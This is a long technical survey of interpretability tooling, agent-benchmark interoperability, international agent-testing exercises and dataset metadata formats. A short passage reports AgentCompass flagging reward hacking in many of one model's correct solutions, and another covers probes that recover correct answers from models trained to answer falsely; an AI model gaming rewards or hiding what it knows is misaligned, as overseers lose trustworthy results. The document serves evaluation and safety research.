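A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the list has 768 numbers. Researchers read or change them with a hook, a function attached to a named point in the model. When the calculation reaches that point, the hook receives the current values and can save or replace them.

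Most methods combine these two operations. A probe is a small classifier trained on saved hidden states, for example to predict whether a statement is true. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states to make some behavior more or less likely. In activation patching, a researcher copies values from one prompt's calculation into another's to see which change the answer.

All of this requires knowing the name of each point, and developers have never agreed on names. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a program finds GPT-2's list of layers at model.transformer.h and LLaMA's at model.model.layers. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives the names of other parts:

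| Part | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | transformer.wte | model.embed_tokens |
| List of layers | transformer.h | model.layers |
| Attention within a layer | attn | self_attn |
| Queries, keys and values | c_attn | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj |
| Start of the feed-forward step | c_fc | gate_proj, up_proj |
| Final normalization | transformer.ln_f | model.norm |

A program that looks for GPT-2's transformer.h in LLaMA stops with an error that takes a minute to fix. Queries, keys and values are harder to handle because the calculation differs as well as the name. LLaMA computes the three vectors separately, while GPT-2 computes them in one operation, c_attn. In the smallest GPT-2 model, c_attn returns 2,304 numbers per token, and the first 768 are the query. A tool that needs only the query has to extract those 768 numbers, so renaming c_attn isn't enough.

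### Rewriting the model or keeping the original code

TransformerLens, created by Neel Nanda, originally relied on reimplementing models. Its HookedTransformer is a general transformer into which the library loads the parameters of GPT-2, LLaMA and other models. Hooks have the same names in every model, so researchers can reuse an analysis across models. But developers have to reimplement each new architecture within HookedTransformer. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any departure from Hugging Face's code could introduce a bug.

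In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny numerical error can grow. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. If the last expert to qualify scores 0.2001 and the next scores 0.2000, an error of 0.0002 can send the token to a different expert, which computes a different output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for the rewritten Mixtral, in 16-bit arithmetic, the errors in the final token scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. These errors are small overall, but they can be much larger for tokens that switch experts.

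NNsight keeps a model's original code and works with any PyTorch model, so a new architecture needs no rewriting. According to its documentation, the researcher opens a tracing block and writes ordinary Python that reads or overwrites a layer's output, and the program carries out each instruction when the model reaches that layer. However, every model keeps its own names for its components, and a change in Hugging Face's code can break the researcher's program. NNsight can also run the same block on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a set of shared servers for models too large for a researcher's own computer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a browser tool that relies on those servers and is designed for people without machine-learning training.

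A third design puts uniform names on top of the original code. The small library nnterp, which extends NNsight, has a list of renaming rules for each architecture, so GPT-2's transformer.h becomes layers. The old names still work. In every supported model, model.layers_output[5] returns the output of the sixth layer (Python counts from zero) (Dumas 2025, *nnterp*). TransformerLens 3, released in April 2026, adopted a similar design called TransformerBridge, which wraps Hugging Face's own model and needs one adapter per architecture.

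### What a bridge adapter must define

According to TransformerLens, an adapter has three parts:

1. *Settings.* These record, for example, which kind of normalization the model uses, how it represents word order, and whether it has fewer key and value heads than query heads. (Heads are the parallel parts of an attention step.)
2. *Component map.* This connects each uniform name to Hugging Face's name and to a type of component. GPT-2's attention needs a type that can split the combined output, and Mixtral needs one for experts in place of the ordinary feed-forward step.
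3. *Weight conversions.* These rearrange the stored parameters so that each attention head has its own table.

Mistakes are easy to make when converting weights. Suppose a model has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, each using 128 rows. The key table then has 8 × 128 = 1,024 rows. An adapter that used the number of query heads would split the table into 32 blocks of 32 rows, which also total 1,024, so this step would raise no error. TransformerLens's instructions for adapter authors include checking the shapes of the weights, which would catch this mistake. A verification suite also compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model.

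Some adapters change the model they wrap. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* describes one for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, that works around a bug in Hugging Face's code. The adapter also switches the model to "eager" attention, a plain, slower version that lets hooks access the attention probabilities. nnterp makes the same switch when a user asks for those probabilities. Verma found with vLLM that different attention code can change a model's answers, so a researcher who switches to eager attention may be studying a slightly different calculation from the one users run.

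Moving from the old TransformerLens to the bridge can also change a researcher's measurements. The old version adjusted a model's parameters on loading, which simplified some analyses without changing the model's predictions. The bridge leaves the parameters as they are. Suppose a layer adds 5, 3 and 1 to the scores of the only three tokens in a vocabulary. Centering, one of the old adjustments, subtracts the average, which gives 2, 0 and −2. The model's probabilities are the same either way because they depend only on the differences between scores. But a researcher who measures how much the layer supports the first token gets 2 from the old version and 5 from the bridge. According to the migration guide, this is the biggest change in behavior, and the command enable_compatibility_mode() restores the old processing. The old hook names still work, so someone who forgets the command gets no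 error.

### The checks nnterp runs on loading

Dumas wanted to catch such errors before an experiment starts, so nnterp tests every model when it loads. It checks that

1. each layer's output has the expected shape (prompts × tokens × size of the hidden state);
2. the attention probabilities for each token add up to 1, if the user has switched them on;
3. changing an internal value changes the model's output; and
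4. skipping layers preserves causality, so that later steps still depend only on earlier ones.

The third check is useful because a program can easily overwrite a copy of the values and leave the model unchanged. A researcher would then see no effect and might conclude that the layer doesn't matter.

Dumas calls the checks sanity tests, not proof of correctness. For instance, a hidden state has the same shape before and after normalization, so a shape test can't show whether a hook reads the right one. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that some models may alter the attention probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. The library also warns users if nobody has tested it with their versions of NNsight and Transformers. This warning is probably as valuable as the checks, given what happened with one update.

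### A silent failure in Transformers 4.54

Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a LLaMA or Qwen layer returned a tuple, a Python container for several items. The first item was the tensor (a block of numbers) with the hidden states, so researchers extracted it with output[0]. From 4.54 on, these layers returned the tensor itself. Python also accepts output[0] for a tensor, but it then selects only the first prompt in the batch.

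For a batch of 32 prompts with 10 tokens each and 4,096 numbers per token, the change looks like this:

| | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| The layer returns | a tuple holding a 32 × 10 × 4,096 tensor | a 32 × 10 × 4,096 tensor |
| output[0] gives | all 32 prompts (32 × 10 × 4,096) | the first prompt only (10 × 4,096) |

Some programs would stop at this point. Code that pairs each prompt with a label would have 32 labels for 10 rows of numbers. Steering code would usually keep running, because adding a vector of 4,096 numbers works equally well on one prompt or on 32. Suppose a steering vector raises a model's refusal rate from 20% to 80%. If the program steers only the first prompt in each batch of 32, the measured rate is

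(80 + 31 × 20) / 32 ≈ 21.9%.

The researcher would conclude that the vector hardly works. If the vector were meant to suppress refusals, the bug would make the model's safety training look much more robust than it is. A quick trial with a single prompt would not reveal the problem, because the batch would then contain only the first prompt.

nnterp's tests caught the change on the day of the release. Dumas writes that it caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but names none of them, so it is unclear how many published results it affected.

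Software that supplied layers to Transformers using the old convention failed visibly. An Nvidia example replaced LLaMA's layers with Nvidia's own, which still returned a tuple when Transformers expected a tensor. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) reports that the example crashed and attributes this to version 4.57, not 4.54. Nvidia merged the fix within three weeks.

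The change is not among the six breaking changes listed in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, so even a careful reader of the release notes could have missed it. The notes also describe moving the code that handles hidden states out of the model files to make those files easier to read, which is probably where the change came from. Hugging Face now collects hidden states with its own hooks, so programs that request them through the official option should have been unaffected. The maintainers may well consider what a single layer returns to be an internal detail. Interpretability tools rely on such details, so they are exposed to changes that other users never notice.

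The two conventions still coexist, even within one model. According to the November 2026 documentation for nnsight, a GPT-2 layer returns a plain tensor, while the attention step inside it returns a tuple.

Hooks can also count the same values twice when training software saves memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them later. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out that the hook then runs twice, so its system skips the second run. If the software recomputed only some of the layers, a hook without this safeguard would double the totals for those layers and make them look more active than the rest.

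### Parts that some models lack

Uniform names help only if every model has the part in question. Reward models, for example, which developers use to score answers during training, are often ordinary transformers except that they output a single score instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. *reward-lens* (2026) explains that TransformerLens builds the vocabulary scores into all its high-level methods. The reward-lens library therefore works directly on Hugging Face's models and measures how each part of the model affects the reward.

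In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron inside an expert has a value only for the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends each token to 8 of 64 experts and uses all experts equally often, a given neuron has no value for seven in eight tokens. A method that compares a neuron's activity across a whole text needs a rule for these gaps, and treating them as zeros would confuse "inactive" with "never computed". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies whole experts instead, using a language model to describe each expert's role from the texts that activate it. Researchers would also like to inspect the router, which is a new part of the model. The bridge has a component for it, but Dumas lists access to the router's scores as future work for nnterp.

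State-space models such as Mamba have no attention, so there are no attention probabilities to read or patch. Mamba passes information between tokens through a short convolution, which mixes neighboring tokens, and through a fixed-size state that summarizes the earlier text. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers, so a method that traces information through attention would work for only part of a hybrid.

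Sparse autoencoders have a different limitation, which is that each one is trained on hidden states from one place in one model. These small networks break a hidden state down into thousands of features, ideally ones that people can interpret. If another model's hidden states are a different size, the autoencoder stops with an error. If the size is the same, as with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (4,096 numbers each), it runs, but a direction that represents deception in one model may mean nothing in the other. Even retraining on the same model may not reproduce the same features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists features that vary with the random seed among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Renaming can put the autoencoder's hook in the right place, but each new model still needs its own training run.

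### Do the methods transfer?

The most direct comparison, though now old, is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024). It applied three methods from transformer research to the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV, and mainly compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset.

The first method was steering. It changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little or no effect on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering therefore transferred to Mamba, but its effects were small in both models. In two larger models, the effects were generally smaller in RWKV than in Llama 2, but varied less from layer to layer. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent models' fixed-size state, which transformers don't have. Combining this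 with ordinary steering slightly increased the effect.

The second method, the tuned lens, shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The simpler logit lens takes the hidden state *h* at that layer and applies the model's own final steps:

scores = Norm(*h*) *W*,

where Norm is the final normalization and *W* turns a hidden state into a score for each token. The tuned lens first adjusts *h* with a matrix *A* and a vector *b*, trained separately for each layer:

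scores = Norm(*Ah* + *b*) *W*.

The logit lens and the tuned lens require only that each layer adds its result to the hidden state, as layers in Mamba and RWKV also do. As in transformers, the lenses' predictions improved steadily with depth, and the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens at every layer.

The third method bears most directly on safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on the hidden states from easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A good probe would find the correct answer even though the model gave the wrong one. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, which is 0.5 by chance.

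| Type of probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The BTLM score used here for contrast pairs, 0.71, is the average of the paper's detailed results for the eleven tasks. The paper's summary table gives 0.52, which would make this Mamba's biggest advantage by far, but that looks like a copying error. With 0.71, the probes work about equally well on both designs, with a small advantage for Mamba. They also have the same weaknesses, doing no better than chance on two of the arithmetic tasks with either model. A related method, which flags unusual hidden states, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, against 0.81 to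 0.85 on BTLM).

All three methods need only the hidden state, which these architectures share, so their success is little evidence about methods that trace a calculation through a model's parts. Paulo and colleagues did not test those methods, and they excluded a hybrid model because it contained attention. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) looked for a circuit, the set of parts responsible for one behavior. The behavior was completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", for which researchers had already found a circuit in GPT-2. The study had to adapt the methods, for example by working out which layers needed to pass information between tokens. It recovered part of the circuit and describes this as initial evidence that circuit methods work well for Mamba. That evidence is weak because it covers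 one sentence pattern in one model, and Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems in late 2026.

Circuit methods have not been broadly tested, even on transformers. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects 13 circuit methods in one toolkit. Six have been tested on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but the other seven have been tested only on GPT-2 with the Mary-and-John task.

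### Current coverage

TransformerLens 3 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2. Its README now puts the number of architecture families at more than 50. The project separately records which models it has verified from end to end, so the 9,000 figure is not a count of tested models. Larson describes the support for Mamba and hybrid models as rough and "proof-of-concept".

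Dumas's paper gives two figures for the number of architecture families nnterp covers, 16 and 21. Its appendix lists 26 model classes, all transformers. Olmo is not on the list, but users can add a model by writing renaming rules for it. Access to attention probabilities was unfinished for four of the classes, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

New designs keep arriving. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists two architectures added on a single day in August 2026, along with explanations of "Qwen Sparse Attention" and "Gated Residuals". An adapter could give such a model familiar hook names within days, but that wouldn't show that interpretability methods remain valid for it. For example, if a gate rescales parts of the hidden state between layers, the logit lens no longer rests on simple addition, and someone would have to test it again.

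### Funding and maintenance

Like many shared tools, the bridge had little funding for the number of people who depend on it. The appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, asked for $10,000 for two months of work by the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the project for the rest of 2025. Nanda paid for the first two months and disclosed that his own research would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had full-time funding to the end of the year. A supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that used TransformerLens, some from safety organizations such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. If that figure is right, the initial request came to about $26 per repository.

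Few people maintain these tools. Meyer had to step back, and Larson, who had begun contributing only the previous autumn, became the main maintainer in February 2026, two months before the release. nnterp (2024) is an even smaller project, with 72 stars and 11 open issues on GitHub in early 2026. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters, which could reduce the work for each new architecture. It would also make the verification suite more important, because a drafted adapter can load correctly and still connect a hook to the wrong place.

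Users are also slow to migrate. CircuitKIT appeared three months after TransformerLens 3 but still runs on version 2.18, although support for the new version is planned. The old HookedTransformer will keep working in version 3, and Larson intends to remove it in version 4. Projects that haven't migrated by then will have to stay on the old release, without the newer architectures that the bridge supports.

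## Attempts to share agent tests between platforms and institutes

People who test agents write an adapter for each benchmark, just as interpretability researchers write one for each model architecture. The benchmark adapters have to handle more. A question list such as MMLU is a file that any harness can read, but an agent test also includes the agent's environment, its tools, a way to reset everything afterwards, and code that checks and scores the outcome.

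How much of this a benchmark supplies varies widely. Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, compare four popular ones:

| | WebArena | SWE-bench | OSWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent works | Private copies of sites such as GitLab and Reddit | A software repository | A full Ubuntu or Windows desktop | The live internet and a set of documents |
| Hosting | One virtual machine (a simulated computer) that tasks share | A small container per task | A virtual machine restored from snapshots | Files to download |
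| Actions | Basic browser control, which most users replace | Shell and Git commands | Mouse and keyboard actions at screen coordinates | None supplied |
| Integration effort | High | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| What limits parallel runs | Slow resets | Disk traffic | At least 20 GB of memory per agent | Search quotas and model costs |

WebArena and GAIA both take a lot of work to run. WebArena comes with its own set of websites, and an engineer has to make its network ports work on the local cluster and convert its web pages into a form a model can read. GAIA comes with almost no software, so each team builds its own search tool and PDF reader. GAIA is easy to download, but its scores are hard to compare, because a difference between two teams' scores for the same model may come from their search tools.

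Scores can also change if a platform doesn't reset the test environment between runs. For example, a task might ask the agent to close a ticket in WebArena's copy of GitLab. If the platform doesn't restore the site afterwards, the next agent finds the ticket already closed and may pass by doing nothing. A list of questions doesn't need to be reset, because answering a question doesn't change it.

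### CUBE

Lacoste and colleagues call the work of connecting each benchmark to each platform an "integration tax". They count more than 300 agent benchmarks and expect twice as many by the end of 2026. In March 2026 they published CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments), a proposal for a common interface.

It combines two existing interfaces, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Gym. Anthropic introduced MCP to connect models to outside software. A program that offers tools through MCP answers two main requests: tools/list returns the available tools and the inputs each one needs, and tools/call runs one of them. Gym comes from reinforcement learning. Its "reset" function returns an environment to its starting state, and "step" carries out one action and returns what the agent now sees, along with a reward. MCP doesn't define a score, and Gym's step makes the agent wait until each action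 finishes. With MCP, an agent can plan its next move while a three-second web search runs.

CUBE divides the work into four layers. The task layer covers what an agent sees and does, and how the platform scores it. The benchmark layer lists the tasks, starts them, and manages anything they share, such as WebArena's websites. In the package layer, which covers installation, the benchmark's author declares what the test needs, such as a virtual machine, and the platform decides whether to run it on a laptop, a cluster or a cloud service. The registry is a public catalog that lists each benchmark's license, hardware needs and number of tasks, and links to the code without storing it.

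A run of the GitLab task would go like this:

1. The platform installs the package and starts the benchmark, passing it the network ports it may use and any replacement tools. The benchmark starts its websites.
2. The platform calls cube/tasks to list the tasks and cube/spawn to start one, with a random seed if the task needs it. It gets back an address for that task.
3. It calls cube/reset, which restores the starting state and returns the first observation.
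4. The agent calls tools/list, finds actions such as clicking and typing, and uses tools/call until it has closed the ticket or given up.
5. The platform calls cube/evaluate. The benchmark's own code checks the ticket and returns a reward.
6. The platform calls cube/close to clean up.

The design allows platforms to run the same test differently without triggering an error. Replies from cube/step, a call meant for the agent, include an "info" field where the benchmark's author may put the correct answer or the scoring code to help a judge model explain failures. A platform that passed the whole reply to the agent would reveal this information, and the run would still finish normally. Users can also replace the default browser tools, so two valid CUBE scores on WebArena are comparable only if both records name the tools.

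Every package must include a few debugging tasks and a scripted agent that solves them, and an automatic check confirms that the reward reaches 1.0. This catches a broken environment without paying to run a model. It would miss a scorer that always returned 1.0, but an agent that does nothing, and should score zero, would be an easy addition to catch that. Further tests check that resets work repeatedly and that tasks running in parallel don't affect each other. Keeping parallel tasks separate may be difficult for WebArena, because its tasks share websites and its developers recommend running them one at a time.

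When Lacoste and colleagues published the proposal, they had wrapped nine benchmarks and released a reference implementation. They planned to add connectors to other platforms and hoped to reach a critical mass of benchmarks by the end of 2026. The paper does not measure how much time a wrapper saves or compare a wrapped benchmark's scores with the original's.

### Whether each platform adds one more interface

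CUBE has several rivals and possible partners. The figures for the first four come from Lacoste and colleagues, who have an interest in showing what the others lack.

| Platform | What it does | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor | Runs complete agents, such as Claude Code, in a container for each task | More than 46 adapters, but not WebArena or OSWorld |
| OpenEnv (Meta and Hugging Face) | Lets developers create and share training environments with a Gym-style interface | More than 30 environments |
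| AgentBeats | Turns each benchmark into a judge agent that examines other agents | More than 250 benchmarks |
| HAL (Princeton) | Ranks combinations of model and scaffold, and tracks cost | Coding, web, science and customer service |
| UniACE | Runs every model in one fixed harness | 7 benchmarks |
| AgentCompass | Lets users combine any compatible benchmark, harness and environment | More than 20 benchmarks |

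One objection to projects meant to end fragmentation is that each adds an interface of its own, as the two newest platforms do. *AgentCompass* (2026), which describes its software as of July 2026, defines its own formats for tasks and results. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines another format, in which a benchmark consists of instructions, tools and environments. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory worked on both platforms, yet three of UniACE's seven benchmarks (τ-bench, τ²-bench and BrowseComp) are also in AgentCompass, so each was adapted twice.

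Lacoste and colleagues reply that waiting for one platform to dominate could leave each subfield with its own, and that converter libraries still need a translator for each pairing of benchmark and platform. Their argument depends on adoption, because a common format saves little work until several tools use it. With nine benchmarks and two platforms, CUBE would require seven fewer programs.

The objection is weaker for actions than for the rest of a test. CUBE, AgentBeats, OpenEnv and Harbor all support MCP in some form, so a tool written for one has a fair chance of working in another. They differ in how they start and restore an environment and score the result, which are the parts that originally made agent tests hard to share.

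### Scores change when a benchmark moves

Zhu and colleagues kept each benchmark's tasks and rules for success, but replaced its prompts, tool formats and control loop with their own. They then compared the new success rates with the published ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Original | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
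| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

The first change seems to correct a flaw in the original program, which read actions from plain text and often failed to parse them. UniACE uses structured tool calls instead. The τ-bench result is harder to accept, since GPT-3.5 Turbo now beats the much stronger GPT-4o by 27 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. If so, the score partly measures how well a model suits UniACE, and the harness isn't neutral just because every model uses it. The researchers accept this and claim only to make the harness an explicit condition of the test. It is also unclear how many steps the agents were allowed, because the paper gives a limit of 20 but DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 34.6 on one set of tasks.

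AgentCompass treats the harness as a variable. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44% of the tasks with the Mini-SWE-agent harness and 63% with OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 77% with both, so testing only Claude would not have shown that the choice of harness can affect results.

Once a benchmark is moved, it counts as a new test until someone shows that it matches the original. Harbor's developers run parity experiments to compare an adapted benchmark with the original before they accept the adapter.

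A common platform also records every agent's actions in the same form, which is useful for safety work. *AgentCompass* used such records to look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit without doing the task as intended. It flagged 39% of GLM-5.2's correct solutions on two programming benchmarks, compared with 0.8% of DeepSeek-V4-pro's. The definition is broad and includes suspicious behavior that did not produce the answer. But GLM-5.2 also scored 15 points above its official result on one of those benchmarks.

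### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote its own evaluation software, Inspect, and publishes it as open source. A test in Inspect is called a task and has three main parts. The *dataset* contains the questions or assignments, usually with a target answer. The *solver* produces a response, either with one call to a model or with an agent that uses tools in a loop. The *scorer* compares the response with the target, for example by matching text, running a program or using a judge model.

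Inspect keeps a task's assignments, solver and scorer separate, so another institute can use its own agent as the solver and leave the rest unchanged. Two results from the same task may therefore come from quite different agents, so any record of a score should also name the solver.

Several institutes have built on Inspect. UK AISI offered its partners code that translates different models' replies into Inspect's standard messages and tool calls, and Korea's AI Safety Institute built a testing pipeline on Inspect. Singapore's institute has used other software, including Moonshot (unrelated to the company Moonshot AI). Two institutes that want to share a test may therefore still have to build it twice.

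### The third joint exercise

These institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their second joint exercise tested models in different languages. The third tested agents, and *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) dates it to July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the participants cared more about how to test agents than about the scores.

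One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran all the main tests, and the other participants translated the tasks and graded the results. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks such as AgentHarm, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, but reusing them took a lot of work. The team rewrote chat questions as assignments and wrote many tools by hand. The participants then translated 156 tasks and 132 tools into each of eight languages. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail.

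Such failures could make an agent look unsafe. For harmless requests that an agent might handle carelessly, the grading rules counted both technical failures and real leaks as fails. A broken tool therefore lowered the safety score, whereas a broken setup raises it on HarmBench. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures, so the overall pass rates (33–57% for one model and 14–35% for the other, depending on language) are a poor measure of the agents' safety. The two judge models' grades also differed from those of human graders on 15–41% of tasks.

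The other half measured hacking skills. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of security puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). For Cybench, they used a version written by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All three began with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They then divided up which settings each team would change.

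The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any other factor tested. Higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. Tokens beyond one million brought almost no gain, and uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts. If that holds for other tests, evaluators could halve the number of attempts and lose little precision. These findings come from only two models.

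The teams also found faults in the tests. One InterCode task told the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues blame this for four failures in ten attempts, and every institute that reuses the same task file will repeat the error. In another task, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40% of one model's failed cases and 13% of the other's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, so the faults didn't cause every failure, but they may have led the institutes to underestimate what the models could do, which is a dangerous error in a test of hacking skills.

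### The same scenarios on two pipelines

Institutes in Singapore and Korea later tested how much a result depends on the team that builds the test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve office and customer-service tasks in which an agent could leak data without any attacker. In one, the agent had to send meeting notes to another company but leave out a remark about suing that company. Each institute wrote six of the tasks and ran all twelve on each model ten times. The institutes used the same grading criteria and judge model but built their software separately.

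The Singaporean and Korean pipelines differed in several ways. In Singapore's, a simulated user talked with the agent directly, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Korea connected some tools to live services, while Singapore used imitations or local copies. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. These limits are hard to compare because one step can produce several messages.

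These are the shares of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that agent tests are hard to reproduce on independently built pipelines, but on this measure the two pipelines agree rather well. They rank the models in the same order on both sets of scenarios, and in five of the six pairs the scores differ by at most five points. Some of the remaining gap arises because Singapore left out 17 runs that reached the step limit, all on Korea's scenarios. If those runs count as failures, the scores in each pair for Korea's scenarios differ by at most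 two points.

The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the two pipelines produced different results for competence. Model B was fully safe in 100% of runs on one pipeline and 98% on the other, but fully correct in 58% and 35%, respectively. The correctness ranking also differed between pipelines on Korea's scenarios, where Model B met the most correctness criteria on Singapore's pipeline and Model A met the most on Korea's. Because the pipelines differed in many ways, it is impossible to tell from these results which difference was responsible.

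The agreement on safety needs some caution. An agent that never sends the email can't leak anything in it, so the judge marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, this happened with 2.5% of the criteria on Singapore's pipeline and 19.1% on Korea's. Two similar safety scores may therefore describe different sets of situations. Baek and colleagues publish the "not applicable" rate beside each score, which other safety tests could easily copy. (One published score is wrong. Model A's safety on Singapore's scenarios appears as 80.0%, but the counts beside it, 242 of 284, give 85.2%.)

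Both pipelines used the same judge, so its errors could affect both. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. Baek and colleagues attribute this agreement to the use of narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). Agreement on entire runs was lower, at 91.7% for Singapore's sample, but higher than in the third exercise, which used other tasks and judges.

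### NIST's agent standards

In February 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a program on standards for agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards, community-maintained open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives deadlines in March and April for comments on agent security and on a paper about identity.

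NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes meetings with industry and studies of where standards are missing. Its aims cover how agents work with other software and prove who they act for, but not a common format for agent tests. Identity standards could still help testers, for example by making it easier to tell which agent took an action. So far, CAISI's version of Cybench has contributed more clearly to shared testing, because evaluators from three other governments have used it.

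### How much testing these efforts saved

The hacking half of the third exercise offers the best evidence of saved work. Beyond the common starting point, the three institutes list nine variations in temperature, token limit, prompts and tools. Because they shared benchmarks and settings, they could divide the variations among themselves and needed nine sets of runs, instead of the 27 needed if each institute had run all nine. This comparison overstates the saving if no institute would have run all nine alone, and Seah and colleagues don't report staff hours.

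In the fraud and leakage half, the other participants did not have to set up the tests, and in return they did the translation and grading. Singapore and Korea deliberately repeated each other's runs. Each institute had to write only six of its twelve scenarios, but both built all twelve environments. Because they used separate pipelines, they could see that the pipeline affected correctness more than safety.

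The published evidence for the platforms is mostly a count of benchmarks. Others can reuse Harbor's 46 adapters, but the number doesn't show how many safety teams have done so. Safety is also a small part of what the newer platforms offer. It is not among AgentCompass's five categories, and only one of UniACE's seven benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench, is a safety test. Lacoste and colleagues could test their claim by recording how long an engineer takes to connect a safety benchmark to two platforms, with and without CUBE, and whether the scores match those from the original benchmark.

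## Field evidence on dataset descriptions and model files

Agent tests are hard to share because they include working software. Datasets can also be hard to share, even though they are only files, because a program can open every file without an error and still misread the contents.

Loading a dataset correctly requires knowing which files belong to it, what each column or image represents, and whether a value such as 20230106 is a number or a date. It also requires knowing the splits, the parts reserved for training and for testing. If a program merges them, a model may train on the test data and then score too high. Users also need to know where the data came from and what its license allows, which a program usually can't work out from the files.

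### How Croissant describes a dataset

Croissant is MLCommons' format for recording this information. A Croissant record is a text file that accompanies a dataset and leaves the data unchanged. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, describe four layers:

1. *Dataset metadata.* This layer gives the name, description, version, license and citation, using the vocabulary of Schema.org, which search engines already understand.
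2. *Resources.* This layer lists the files. A single file has an address and a hash, and a pattern such as "*.jpg" can cover thousands of images at once.
3. *Structure.* This layer arranges the contents into records with fields, and gives the source and data type of each field.
4. *Semantics.* This layer adds meanings specific to machine learning, such as which field is the label and which records belong to the test split.

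The structure layer does the most to prevent unnoticed differences. For example, PASS is a collection of photographs with a separate table of details about them. Its record specifies that a program should remove ".jpg" from each image's file name and find the result in the table's "hash" column. For an image named 4f2a.jpg, the program reads the latitude and longitude from the row for 4f2a. Without this rule, somebody might assume that the images and rows were in the same order and attach the wrong locations to the photographs.

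The hash in the resources layer shows whether a file has changed since somebody wrote the record. It would not have detected the mismatch in HELM's Entity-Matching test, where a new version of pandas selected different rows from unchanged data.

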